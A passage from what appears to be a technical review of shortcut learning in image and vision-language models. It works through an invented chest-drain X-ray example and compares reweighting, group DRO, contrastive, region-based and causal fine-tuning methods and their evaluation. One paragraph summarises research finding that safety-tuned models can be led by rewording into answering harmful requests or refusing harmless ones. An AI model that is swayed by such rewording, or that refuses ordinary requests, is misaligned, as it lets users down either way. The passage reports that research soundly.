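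These weights generally can't be recovered from the trained model and unlabelled test data, so somebody has to know how common drains were in the training data. Suppose the new patients are all untreated and half have a collapsed-looking lung edge. An ideal combined model would give the same four scores whether its training data came from the original hospital or from one where 57% of patients have pneumothorax, 95% of those patients have a drain and 10% of the others do. If the lung edge at the second hospital looks collapsed in 82% of patients with pneumothorax and 8% of those without, half of all edges would again look collapsed, but the correct averages would be 93% and 21% instead of 88% and 12%.

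Equal weights are a reasonable fallback. They give 71% for a collapsed-looking edge and 36% for a normal one. Neither number is a correct probability, but a 50% cut-off gives the right diagnosis in both cases. Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights rank cases as well as the best weights do, if the editor is perfect and the shortcut and the relevant content are independent among cases with the same label.

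They also tried weighting each edited text by the probability the language model assigned to it. They trained six language models on data with a strong shortcut, then tested them on data in which the shortcut's correlation with the label was reversed. One task was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut.

| Method | AUROC, trained on whole texts | AUROC, trained on labels only |
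|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 0.271 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.913 | 0.945 |
| Weights from the model's text probabilities | 0.930 | 0.814 |
| Training on balanced data | 0.938 | 0.945 |

The model's averaging weights worked well only when it had learned to predict the texts as well as the labels. A model that answers questions about X-rays usually gives probabilities for its words, not for the X-ray, so it can't supply such weights for an X-ray with the drain edited out. Its predictions could still be averaged with equal weights, but every diagnosis would then depend on a new edit. If that edit shrank the lung collapse while erasing the drain, the average could miss a pneumothorax that was clear in the original image.

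## Fine-tuning methods that do not need edited images

A hospital that cannot reliably erase a drain from an X-ray can still fine-tune a model in ways that discourage it from using the drain as a shortcut. It can change how much each X-ray counts in training, what the loss function penalizes, or which of the model's weights it updates.

### Giving rare groups more weight

The invented hospital's 1,000 X-rays already include the cases that expose the drain rule, namely 50 collapsed lungs without a drain and 25 drains without a collapse. They have little influence on ordinary training because they make up only 7.5% of the data. Upsampling draws them more often. If n is the number of images, n_g the number in group g and G the number of groups, then all groups have equal influence when each image in group g has the weight

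$$w_g = \frac{n}{G\,n_g}$$

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and R_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, multiplies it by e^{ηR_g} after each training step, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The step size η controls how fast they change.

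The next table shows the results of applying both methods to the combined model from the background section, which makes the best use of the drain and the lung edge on the original data. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. The last column starts from 25% for every group and uses η = 1, which is larger than usual.

| Group | X-rays | Upsampling weight per X-ray | Combined model's loss | Group DRO weight after one update |
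|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 450 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 9.6% |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 50 | 5 | 1.24 | 31.6% |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 25 | 10 | 1.68 | 48.9% |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 475 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 9.9% |

After upsampling, drains are equally common in both classes, so an ideal model would ignore them, as it would after training on a full set of edited X-rays. Group DRO has the same ideal solution here. A model that uses only the lung edge has a loss of 0.37 in each of the four groups. No model can get below 0.37 in all four, because that is the lowest possible average loss when the groups have equal weight.

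The methods behave differently when some groups are harder than others. If untreated collapses are smaller and harder to see, group DRO gives them extra weight even after the model stops relying on drains, so the model detects more collapses but also raises more false alarms. Group DRO also gives extra weight to groups with many wrong labels, because no useful feature can reduce the loss on the mislabeled images.

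Neither method adds patients. The lung-edge rule is right for 22 of the 25 patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, so its true accuracy in this group could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 97%, however often training repeats their X-rays. Because a few images carry so much weight, an average over the upsampled data is about as precise as one over 249 equally weighted X-rays. A large model may also memorise these 25 patients' X-rays, so group DRO is normally used with strong regularisation, a penalty or limit that discourages memorising. Weighting the groups equally also sets the disease rate in training to 50%, so a clinic where one patient in ten has pneumothorax would have to recalibrate the scores.

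### Retraining only the last layer

A model with a shortcut may still have good features but combine them badly. The combined model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of pneumothorax to the probability of no pneumothorax, are the sum of two terms. The lung edge contributes +1.99 if it looks collapsed and −1.99 if it looks normal. The drain term is +2.89 if a drain is present and −2.25 if not. For a collapsed-looking edge without a drain, the sum is −0.26, which is a 43.6% probability of pneumothorax, so the model misses the disease.

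Last-layer retraining freezes everything before this sum and refits the sum on a small dataset with balanced groups. The terms for the drain then shrink to zero, and the lung edge alone gives 88%. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that this method could match much more complex ones on standard image benchmarks, including Waterbirds.

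The main practical advantage of last-layer retraining is that it needs drain labels only for the balanced set, while upsampling and group DRO need one for every training X-ray. For the invented hospital, the balanced set could be 25 X-rays from each group, 100 in all. But the method cannot recover evidence that the features lack. In the study of small pneumothoraces described in the background section, simple classifiers using most models' features did no better than guessing when there was no drain. Reweighting such features would remove the shortcut but leave nothing to replace it.

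### Losses that name the shortcut

Yang and colleagues, whose accuracy gaps appeared earlier as a way of finding shortcuts, also propose a way to train against them. They add up to four terms to CLIP's usual loss, all with the same form. For an example i, let p range over the examples in the same group and q over those in other groups. With a and b as embeddings and τ as the temperature, each term averages

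$$-\log\frac{e^{\langle a_i,b_p\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{p'}e^{\langle a_i,b_{p'}\rangle/\tau}+\sum_q e^{\langle a_i,b_q\rangle/\tau}}$$

which falls as members of a group move together and away from everyone else. Two of the terms define groups by class, one for images and one for sentences. The other two also use the spurious attribute, again for images and for sentences. On Waterbirds, the image version pulls together pictures of waterbirds on water and separates them from waterbirds on land and from landbirds on either background.

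This method doesn't train the features to be invariant to the spurious attribute. Applied to X-rays, it would separate collapsed lungs with drains from those without, so the features would still record the drain. The hope is that recording the drain separately will stop it from being mixed up with the disease. But the class term pulls the two groups together, so it partly counteracts the term that separates them.

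The image version needs a drain label for every X-ray. The sentence version needs only a description of the shortcut, but it relies on CLIP already connecting the words with what they look like. Yang and colleagues suggest the image version for rare or domain-specific attributes, where that connection may be missing. They trained only the projection layers, which map the encoders' outputs into the shared space, and got these results on Waterbirds:

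| Training | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, worst group | ViT-L/14, average | ViT-L/14, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 44.9% | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| Ordinary classification loss | 93.5% | 54.4% | 96.8% | 58.1% |
| CLIP's usual loss | 81.3% | 77.1% | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| Group DRO | 83.3% | 73.7% | 94.1% | 90.8% |
| Added losses, sentence version | 84.7% | 77.5% | 97.1% | 89.7% |
| Added losses, image version | 83.2% | 77.5% | 96.9% | 90.5% |

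The paper's main gains in worst-group accuracy, 23 points for the smaller model and 32 for the larger, are measured against the ordinary classification loss. CLIP's usual loss alone provides nearly all of this improvement. The added terms contribute 0.4 points on the smaller model and at most 0.8 on the larger, where group DRO did slightly better than the full method. On the smaller model, the gain over the classification loss came with a 9 to 10 point drop in average accuracy.

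Yang and colleagues tried six combinations of the added terms, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 72.0% to 78.2%. Every combination included a term for the shortcut, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of naming the shortcut. Testing the class terms alone would have shown whether the shortcut terms help.

Their other evidence comes from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image areas behind a classifier's score. They measured how well the highlighted area for each class overlapped the bird, then divided the correct class's overlap by the sum of that overlap and the largest overlap for a wrong class. For the smaller model's worst group, this score was 0.587 with the image version of the loss and 0.128 with CLIP's usual loss. But with CLIP's usual loss, landbirds scored about 0.1 on both backgrounds and waterbirds about 0.9 on both. The highlighted area for "waterbird" therefore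 covered the bird regardless of the type of bird or background, so the low score doesn't seem to reflect reliance on backgrounds.

Results on ordinary photographs were mixed. For baby pacifiers, accuracy on images without a baby rose from 30.8% to 96.2%, but the classification loss did equally well, and the test set has only 50 images per class. For can openers, where the shortcut is a visible can, worst-group accuracy was 75% before training and 68% to 76% afterwards, depending on the method. Yang and colleagues point out that can openers vary a lot and their metal parts resemble cans. A chest drain and the edge of a collapsed lung could be hard to separate for a similar reason, since both are thin lines inside the chest.

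### A loss on image regions

RaVL, after finding a cluster of suspicious image regions, fine-tunes a new model to match each class name to the rest of the image. Let R_i be the regions of image i outside the suspicious cluster, S the suspicious regions in the whole batch, and s(r,y) the similarity between region r and class name y. Define

$$m(R,y)=\exp\left(\max_{r\in R} s(r,y)/\tau\right)$$

so that only the best-matching region counts. One loss compares the correct class with the other classes in the batch:

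$$L_R^i=-\log\frac{m(R_i,y_i)}{\sum_j m(R_i,y_j)+\sum_{r\in S}\max_k e^{s(r,y_k)/\tau}}$$

The other compares the right image with other images, and again penalises suspicious regions that match the class:

$$L_A^i=-\log\frac{m(R_i,y_i)}{m(R_i,y_i)+\sum_{j:\,y_j\neq y_i} m(R_j,y_i)+\sum_{r\in S}e^{s(r,y_i)/\tau}}$$

CLIP's usual loss has a weight of 0.8 in the total and these two have 0.2.

For the invented hospital, the losses would push drains away from the word "pneumothorax" and require some other region to match it. If nobody has flagged the hospital marker, that region could be the marker rather than the lung edge. The procedure also depends on being given the right cluster. As described earlier, RaVL's discovery stage could rank the lung edge as the most suspicious feature, and unless an expert intervened, the losses would then teach the model to ignore the disease.

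Varma and colleagues compared RaVL with five other ways of fine-tuning CLIP on photographs with planted shortcuts. They adapted group DRO and the ordinary classification loss by combining each with CLIP's usual loss. Because they froze the text encoder, they used only the image terms of Yang and colleagues' loss. The figures are averages over 192 settings.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
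|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.0% | 31.4% |
| Added classification loss | 68.8% | 32.2% |
| Yang and colleagues' image losses | 69.8% | 33.6% |
| Adapted group DRO | 69.1% | 33.7% |
| Upsampling | 66.6% | 37.8% |
| RaVL | 69.8% | 39.1% |

RaVL had the highest worst-group accuracy, but it was only 1.3 points ahead of upsampling. In the 106 settings where the discovery stage worked best, the lead was 3.1 points (40.8% against 37.7%), which is the 8.2% relative improvement that the paper reports. The lead also depended on the image encoder. With a ResNet-50, ordinary fine-tuning reached 35.8%, upsampling 36.7% and RaVL 36.9%. With the larger ResNet-101, ordinary fine-tuning reached 28.9%, upsampling 38.4% and RaVL 40.4%.

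None of these models is safe to use. The tasks have two to five classes, so random guessing would score 20% to 50% in every group. The comparison also covers only about half of the 363 settings with photographs, those where more than 60% of the regions RaVL singled out contained the planted feature. In the rest, training would more often have penalised the wrong regions.

### Why upsampling comes so close

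In the drain example, weighting the groups equally is enough to make the lung-edge model the best one. A more elaborate loss can't improve on that model, but it may help training reach it when there are few rare examples. This is consistent with *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi et al., 2022), which found that balancing the data rivalled more complicated methods on standard benchmarks.

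Upsampling also had unusual help in this comparison, because Varma and colleagues took the groups from RaVL's discovery stage. Knowing which images belong to a rare group is often the hardest part. The result is therefore partly a success for that stage, and it provides little evidence of how well upsampling would work if a hospital had to guess which X-rays show a drain.

The added classification loss and the adapted group DRO also used upsampling, but both did worse in the worst group than upsampling alone. This may be because they also needed class labels, which Varma and colleagues extracted from the captions. If a caption doesn't mention a couch that is in the picture, the image gets the wrong label, and a classification loss then penalises the model for the right answer.

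RaVL's extra steps seem most useful against strong shortcuts. In the subset of the 106 settings with a ResNet-50 encoder and a planted shortcut worth more than 20 points, RaVL scored 35.3%, compared with 29.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 27.7% for upsampling. A hospital could reasonably try upsampling first, then move to a region loss if performance on the rare groups remains poor and somebody has checked the regions.

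The methods also differ in what the hospital has to know about drains before training starts.

| Method | Information about drains |
|---|---|
| Upsampling or group DRO | A label for every X-ray |
| Last-layer retraining | Labels for a small balanced set |
| Yang and colleagues, image version | A label for every X-ray |
| Yang and colleagues, sentence version | A description that the model already connects with drains |
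| RaVL | None, if the discovery stage picks the right regions |

The hospital needs some X-rays labeled for drains to measure worst-group accuracy, whichever method it uses. Yang and colleagues even used this measure to decide when to stop training.

### "Causal intervention" with a dictionary of confounders

Another family of methods claims to remove confounding with the adjustment formula from the background section, often called the backdoor formula. By ordinary probability,

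$$P(Y|X)=\sum_z P(Y|X,z)\,P(z|X)$$

and the methods replace P(z|X) with P(z) to estimate P(Y|do(X)).

*DeVLBert* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to pretrain a model on about 3 million captioned web images. The model learns by filling in hidden words and objects, so it can pick up accidental associations. For example, a shirt appears in 5.98% of cases where the caption mentions an instrument, probably because the pictures include people. Adjustment lowers this figure to 3.10%.

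The confounders z come from a dictionary of 1,600 object classes and 156 nouns, where each entry is the average of the features of one class or noun. Making a separate prediction for every entry would take too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues average inside the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, instead of averaging the probabilities. They also multiply each P(z) by a learned importance weight.

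The formula gives a causal effect only under strong assumptions. The dictionary must include every common cause of X and Y, or enough variables to block its influence, and must not include effects of X or Y. Every relevant combination of X and z must occur in the data. The model must also estimate P(Y|X,z) correctly, which is difficult when z is an average feature for "person" rather than a record of whether this picture contains one. In the most successful design, the importance weights depend on features of X as well as Y, which brings back the dependence of z on X that the formula is supposed to remove.

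The X-ray example shows how such a method could improve accuracy for the wrong reason. Suppose someone treats the drain as a confounder of the lung edge and pneumothorax, and applies the formula to the invented hospital's data.

| | Collapsed-looking edge | Normal-looking edge |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor formula with the drain as z | 70% | 34% |
| The same, averaging inside the softmax | 90% | 14% |
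| Probability from the lung edge alone | 88% | 12% |
| Actual effect of setting the edge from outside | 50% | 50% |

The drain is an effect of the disease, not a confounder, so the first row isn't a causal effect. If somebody painted a collapsed edge onto every X-ray, half of the patients would still have pneumothorax, as the last row shows. Yet with a cut-off at 50%, the misapplied formula diagnoses 88% of patients correctly in every group, while the combined model's worst-group accuracy is 0%. The approximation changes the supposed causal effect by 20 points, but it even brings the numbers closer to the useful ones in the third row. Averaging over drains helps because the prediction no longer depends on whether this patient has one, and this works even if the drain isn't a confounder.

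The benchmark results for DeVLBert fit a non-causal explanation equally well. The final design ranked the right image first for 61.6% of captions, compared with 58.2% for the model it was based on. Without fine-tuning for that task, the figures were 36.0% and 31.9%, but three of the other designs scored below 31.9%, one of them 25.4%, although all apply the same formula. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences largely to how each design interferes with ordinary training. They also say they aim for better representations, not strict causal inference. Keeping the architecture but filling the dictionary with random vectors would help show whether the dictionary's contents matter.

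*Text-Driven Causal Representation Learning for Source-Free Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to visual styles. The method trains only on CLIP's embeddings of sentences such as "a cat in a sketch style". A small network converts each embedding into six styles (sketch, cartoon, photo, surrealism, minimalist and retro), and a classifier uses the average of the six. At test time, the same network processes embeddings of real images.

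The derivation assumes that class and style are independent and ends with an ordinary conditional probability, P(Y|class features). Under that assumption, style can't confound the relation between the class features and the label, so the adjustment has nothing to correct. The training set has no such confounding either, because it pairs every class with every style. The method is easier to understand as a way of standardising style.

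The method may still work well. Its average accuracy over four collections was 81.7% with a medium-sized CLIP model, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier methods. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the features still reveal style. On one collection with four styles, a style classifier's loss rose from 0.34 to 1.15 after the conversion. Guessing among four equally common styles would give a loss of 1.39. This is more direct evidence than accuracy that the method removes style information, but the test covered only picture styles. A hospital would need to add drains to the dictionary and check that CLIP's sentences about drains match how drains change an X-ray.

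### Causal fine-tuning with stated assumptions

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, fine-tune BERT, a text model, and keep a frozen copy of the original, so each input has two representations, one from each model. Their method looks for a stable component C that both representations contain. It takes a second component, Φ, from low-level features of the text, which are more likely to reflect spurious cues.

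Their graph assumes that the text affects the label, that C is the only link between the two representations, and that C carries the whole effect of Φ on the label. It also assumes that the change between training and use acts only on a spurious part of the fine-tuned representation. Hidden common causes may affect both Φ and the label. If these assumptions hold and it is possible to recover C, then

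$$p(y|do(x))=\sum_{\Phi',x'}p(y|\Phi',C)\,p(\Phi'|x')\,p(x')$$

where C comes from the current input x and Φ′ from other inputs x′. This resembles the front-door formula, which handles unmeasured confounders by using a variable that transmits the effect. In practice, the method combines each text's C with the Φ of 20 randomly chosen texts from the same batch and averages the predictions.

In one experiment, Yu and colleagues added a made-up website name to product reviews so that it matched the sentiment label 90% of the time in the training data but less often in the test data. The scores are F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

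| Method | 90% match | 50% match | 10% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| Averaging weights from several points in training | 91.3 | 69.6 | 47.4 |
| Causal fine-tuning | 90.6 | 70.1 | 49.2 |
| Causal fine-tuning without averaging over Φ | 90.0 | 52.7 | 15.1 |
| Causal fine-tuning with two identical representations | 91.2 | 64.4 | 37.2 |

The last two rows are the most informative. Without the averaging step, the model relied on the website names more than it did after ordinary fine-tuning, so this step matters here. When the two representations were identical, the method lost its advantage, as the theory predicts. Few of the papers on "causal intervention" include a test like this that could disprove their explanation.

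Even so, the evidence for a specifically causal benefit is limited. Averaging the model's weights over training, which involves no causal assumptions, worked nearly as well. In another experiment, which used common words such as "the" as the shortcut, weight averaging did better than causal fine-tuning under moderate changes, scoring 62.9 against 58.4 on Yelp reviews at a 10% match. Causal fine-tuning did better only when Yu and colleagues strengthened the planted shortcut, and only by about one point or less. They describe C as a learned proxy and don't claim to have recovered a true causal variable.

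The assumptions would also need to change for X-rays. A collapsed lung affects the image, not the reverse, so the graph could at most describe how a radiologist reads the image. If the original model had already learned about drains from medical reports, drains would appear in both representations, and the method could treat them as part of the stable component.

### How many weights to update

Fine-tuning all the weights can damage useful features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) explains one way this happens. Training often starts with a good pretrained network and a random final layer. The early errors come mainly from the final layer, but full fine-tuning also changes the features to compensate. Features of the training images shift while features needed only for other images do not, so the final layer no longer fits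 both. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning scored on average about 2 points higher than training only the final layer when tested on familiar data, but about 7 points lower on shifted data. Training the final layer first and then the whole network reduced the problem.

Updating a model less doesn't necessarily make it rely less on shortcuts. Suppose the hospital freezes an encoder whose features reveal the lung edge correctly only 65% of the time. If an image showed a collapsed-looking edge and no drain, the best classifier using those features and the drain would give a 16% chance of pneumothorax. If deeper fine-tuning raised the reliability of the lung edge to 88%, the chance would be 44%, and at 95% it would be 67%, enough for the right diagnosis. The drain would no longer determine the diagnosis, even with training on the original, unbalanced data, because the model had learned to recognize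 the disease better.

Deeper updating can also make the drain easier to read from the model's features. Which effect is larger depends on the pretrained features and the data, and the review by Phuntsho and colleagues accordingly found no consistent ranking of update depths. The review provides less evidence about shortcuts than its size suggests, because only 97 of the 322 published studies with controlled comparisons included a suitable comparison tested on independent external data. When the test data come from the same hospital as the training set, a method may look more accurate because it has learned to detect the drain better.

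Update depth and data are therefore best chosen together. With balanced groups, the drain does not help predict the label, so updating more weights can help the model learn the lung edge instead. With only a few dozen rare cases, updating all the weights makes the model more likely to memorise them, so last-layer retraining is safer.

### Separating disease features from drain features

Feature disentanglement aims to store the disease and the shortcut in separate parts of the model's features, so that the diagnosis can use only the disease part. A common method uses an adversary, a second classifier trained to detect drains from the disease part. Training rewards features that make the diagnosis accurate and the adversary inaccurate. Other versions replace the adversary with a direct measure of statistical dependence between the two parts.

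For the drain, such a penalty should compare patients with the same diagnosis, as the independence condition for counterfactual invariance does. An adversary trained on all the X-rays together could detect drains from the lung edge, and training would weaken this causal feature to prevent that. Upsampling the four groups to equal weight avoids the problem. The lung edge then looks collapsed in half of the X-rays with a drain and half of those without, so training can hide the drain from the adversary without weakening the causal feature.

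An adversary's failure to detect the drain is also weak evidence of separation, since a stronger classifier might still detect it. It is better to train a new probe afterwards and then check whether the diagnosis changes with the drain and with the lung edge.

### Unlearning a shortcut

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of certain training data, or a certain ability, from a model that has already been trained. Deciding what the model should forget is harder for a shortcut than for one patient's records. In the X-ray example, the 450 patients with both pneumothorax and a drain created the shortcut. If the model forgot all of them, the remaining data would contain 25 drains, none of them in a patient with pneumothorax, so a drain would count as proof that the lung had not collapsed.

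Making drains uninformative by removing patients from this group alone would require the model to forget all but about three of the 450, and with them most of its examples of collapsed lungs. Forgetting what a drain looks like is no better, because a model that writes reports still has to mention drains. Unlearning should target the link between the drain and the diagnosis, which means reducing the drain terms in the earlier sum to zero and no further. It therefore needs the same information about groups as rebalancing, and may offer little advantage over it unless retraining is too expensive.

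Safety fine-tuning can also teach a model shortcuts. Developers train VLMs to refuse harmful requests using examples of harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. *Safety Mirage* (2026) found that this training can tie refusal to the surface wording of a request. Small changes in wording could then lead a model to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. A safety test with wording similar to the training examples would miss both problems.

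The paper proposes unlearning as an alternative. Unlearning makes the model less likely to produce the harmful content rather than teaching it to refuse, so there is no refusal label for the wording to correlate with. This removes one way the model can learn the shortcut, but the examples to forget still have to vary in wording. If they all share a phrase, the model may learn to suppress whatever follows that phrase and keep the harmful knowledge.

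## Testing on data from new sites and populations

However a hospital has fine-tuned its model, it can look for a shortcut without editing images, by testing the model on patients from somewhere else. A new site only helps if the suspected correlation is weaker there. If π is the share of patients with pneumothorax, a the share of those who have a drain, and b the share of other patients who have one, the drain rule's accuracy is

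$$\pi a + (1-\pi)(1-b)$$

The next table applies this to four invented sites where half the patients have pneumothorax and the lung edge is as easy to read as before.

| Test site | a | b | Drain rule | Lung-edge rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same routine as the first hospital | 90% | 5% | 92.5% | 88% |
| Slightly slower treatment | 82% | 5% | 88.5% | 88% |
| Emergency department, before treatment | 0% | 0% | 50% | 88% |
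| Recovery ward with some new collapses | 10% | 90% | 10% | 88% |

At the first two sites, a model that uses the drain shortcut scores higher than one that doesn't, even though every patient is new. Drains are not correlated with collapsed lungs in the emergency department, and the correlation is reversed in the recovery ward, where most patients with drains have lungs that have already re-expanded. Only the emergency department and the recovery ward therefore test whether a model relies on the shortcut.

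Average accuracy depends on how many patients of each kind a site has, so the analyst should also report worst-group accuracy. The first hospital's own data could give only a rough estimate of that figure. If a model is right for 44 of 50 untreated collapses, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 76% to 94%. If it is right for 440 of 500 from an emergency department, the range is 85% to 91%.

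New sites also differ in their machines, patients and labelling habits, any of which can lower accuracy. Breaking results down by group helps to separate these causes from reliance on a spurious feature. Blurred images might lower the lung-edge rule's accuracy to 80% in all four combinations of disease and drain, whereas a model that relies on drains fails only when one is present without the other. Without a breakdown, a drop in accuracy is hard to explain. The adapter that made MedGemma-4B more consistent also made it less accurate on Spanish X-rays, but the drop alone doesn't show what the adapter had learned.

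Breaking down results by group also requires someone to have recorded the relevant attribute. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the usual medical practice of splitting results by attributes in patient records misses groups that differ in an unrecorded property of the image signal.

### The chest-drain subgroup

The 2019 study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues is a real case like the example. It didn't need data from a second hospital because its collection already included untreated patients. Besides the AUROC gap described in the background section, the study reports a positive predictive value, the share of the network's pneumothorax diagnoses that were right, of 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. Part of that difference may arise because four in five cases had a drain. If both figures count the same false alarms,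 a network that detected both kinds of case equally well would still have a positive predictive value of only 0.69 without drains.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested whether a program could have found this subgroup without a radiologist, by clustering the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the cases had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. Clustering was much less useful on a collection of bone X-rays, where metal hardware was about equally common in both clusters (29% and 26%) even though the network performed better on images with hardware.

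A shortcut can also look like a difference between populations. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women, which might suggest an anatomical cause. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) noted that drains were not equally common in the two sexes, and compared classifiers on CheXpert with the natural distribution of drains and with a balanced one. The gap between the sexes was significant with the natural distribution (p < 0.001) but not with the balanced one (p > 0.1). A gap may have remained after balancing, but the result suggests that drains caused much of the original one. A hospital that tested only by sex would have found the gap but not the role of drains.

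These networks took only images as input. The 2025 and 2026 comparisons on chest X-ray VLMs, described in the background section, use the same design and share its main weakness, which is that untreated collapsed lungs may be harder to see than treated ones.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a similar test for natural photographs. They collected pictures of animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then had one CLIP model classify the photographs without fine-tuning. They kept the animals whose backgrounds changed the model's accuracy by more than 5 percentage points, and called the background with the highest accuracy "easy" and the one with the lowest "hard". Their dataset, CounterAnimal,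 has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% on grass. It recognised 87.76% of vultures against the sky and 41.84% in trees.

The next table shows some of the other CLIP models they tested. The encoders range in size from ViT-B/32 to ViT-bigG/14. LAION and DataComp are collections of captioned images from the web. The last column is the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones, calculated from the accuracies.

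| Encoder and training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION400M (chose the photographs) | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 | 1.92 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION400M | 73.11 | 52.17 | 20.94 | 1.78 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION2B | 73.18 | 53.18 | 20.00 | 1.75 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION2B | 82.23 | 66.27 | 15.96 | 1.90 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION2B | 87.57 | 76.96 | 10.61 | 1.85 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp1B | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 | 1.88 |

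The model in the first row has the largest drop partly because its own errors defined the groups. Among the others, models with larger encoders and cleaner training data have smaller drops, but training ViT-B/16 on five times as much LAION data made little difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that scale and data quality make CLIP more robust. But the hard backgrounds nearly double the error rate of both weak and strong models, so the stronger models may just be better at recognising animals on any background.

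Hard photographs may also be hard for reasons unrelated to the background. Wang and colleagues partly answer this by showing that classifiers trained on ImageNet lose less accuracy on them than CLIP models do. If the animals were just smaller or better hidden, those classifiers should have similar trouble. But selecting photographs by a CLIP model's errors favours those that CLIP models tend to misclassify, whether or not the background is the cause. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise argues that reliance on backgrounds can't account for the whole accuracy gap. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) adds that high accuracy doesn't prove a model relies on the animal either, and introduces COVAR, a dataset of controlled variants, to compare 18 versions of CLIP.

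CounterAnimal can also test models after adaptation. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) pairs similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, and trains a classifier on data where each appears on only one background. The test set combines the reverse pairings with held-out photographs of the familiar ones. This is a severe test, because the bird and the background predict the label equally well in the training data. Success would therefore reflect what the model learned before adaptation rather than what it learned from the domain data. The familiar and reversed pairings need separate scores, since a classifier that relied on the background would get the familiar ones right and the reversed ones wrong, and its average would depend on the proportion of each.

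### Do causal features predict better elsewhere?

If causal mechanisms stay the same from place to place, a model restricted to causal features should lose less accuracy when it is used somewhere new. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables of facts about people, not images. Each task's training and test domains differed in some recorded attribute, such as racial group in the diabetes task.

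They sorted the features using published research and, for some medical tasks, a practitioner's advice. A feature was *causal* if it almost certainly affected the target and it was hard to argue that the target affected the feature. The *arguably causal* set also included features that plausibly affected the target, even if the target might affect them too. *Anti-causal* features were effects of the target. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features were causal (education, sex, marital status and former smoking). Obesity and diet were arguably causal, and high blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

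In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the best accuracy in both the old and the new domains, up to error bars. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain. Models with only causal features often did little more than predict the more common answer. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had any. Nastl and Hardt also tried removing causal features one at a time and drawing 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost none of these smaller sets beat the full set. The exceptions all came from predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, and they involved dropping the skill that the question tested, one of the clearest causes in the study.

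Nastl and Hardt define causal features as causes of the target, which limits what their results imply for X-rays. The lung edge is an effect of pneumothorax, so they would class it as anti-causal, along with the drain. Their results are evidence against discarding effects such as the lung edge, but they don't show which effects to trust. The causal models for hospital mortality also used only 5 of the 7,491 features, so they lacked a lot of information, whether or not it was stable.

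Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, dispute how the features were classified. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in predicting income, were among those whose relation to the target changed most across domains. For many features labelled non-causal, that relation barely changed. They infer that the labels were wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders. This is a reasonable explanation for the three tasks, but it gives little help to someone choosing features in advance. If a change across domains is enough to show that a feature wasn't properly causal, no experiment could count against using causal features.

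Their other reply concerns the size of the shift. They generated data from

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

where x is the causal feature, **r** holds the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. When s was still 1 in the test data, the model with all features did better. When s was −1, the model with x alone did better. The crossing point is easy to work out if x and **r** are independent with mean zero. Let V be the variance of **b**ᵀ**r** and let the noise have variance 1. With plenty of training data, the expected squared errors are

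$$\text{all features: } 1+(1-s)^2V \qquad\qquad x \text{ alone: } 1+s^2V$$

so the full model wins whenever s is above ½. The non-causal relation has to lose half its strength before discarding it pays. The drain behaves in the same way, since the drain rule beats the lung-edge rule until the difference between a and b falls below 76 points.

Nastl and Hardt largely agree about the theory. Their own simulations also needed a strong shift before causal features performed better, and they present their study as a challenge to how realistic the assumptions are. For a hospital, the disagreement is about whether the shift to the next site will be mild or strong, like the shift to the emergency department, which can't be determined from an average over 16 unrelated tasks.

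### Ordinary training against specialised methods

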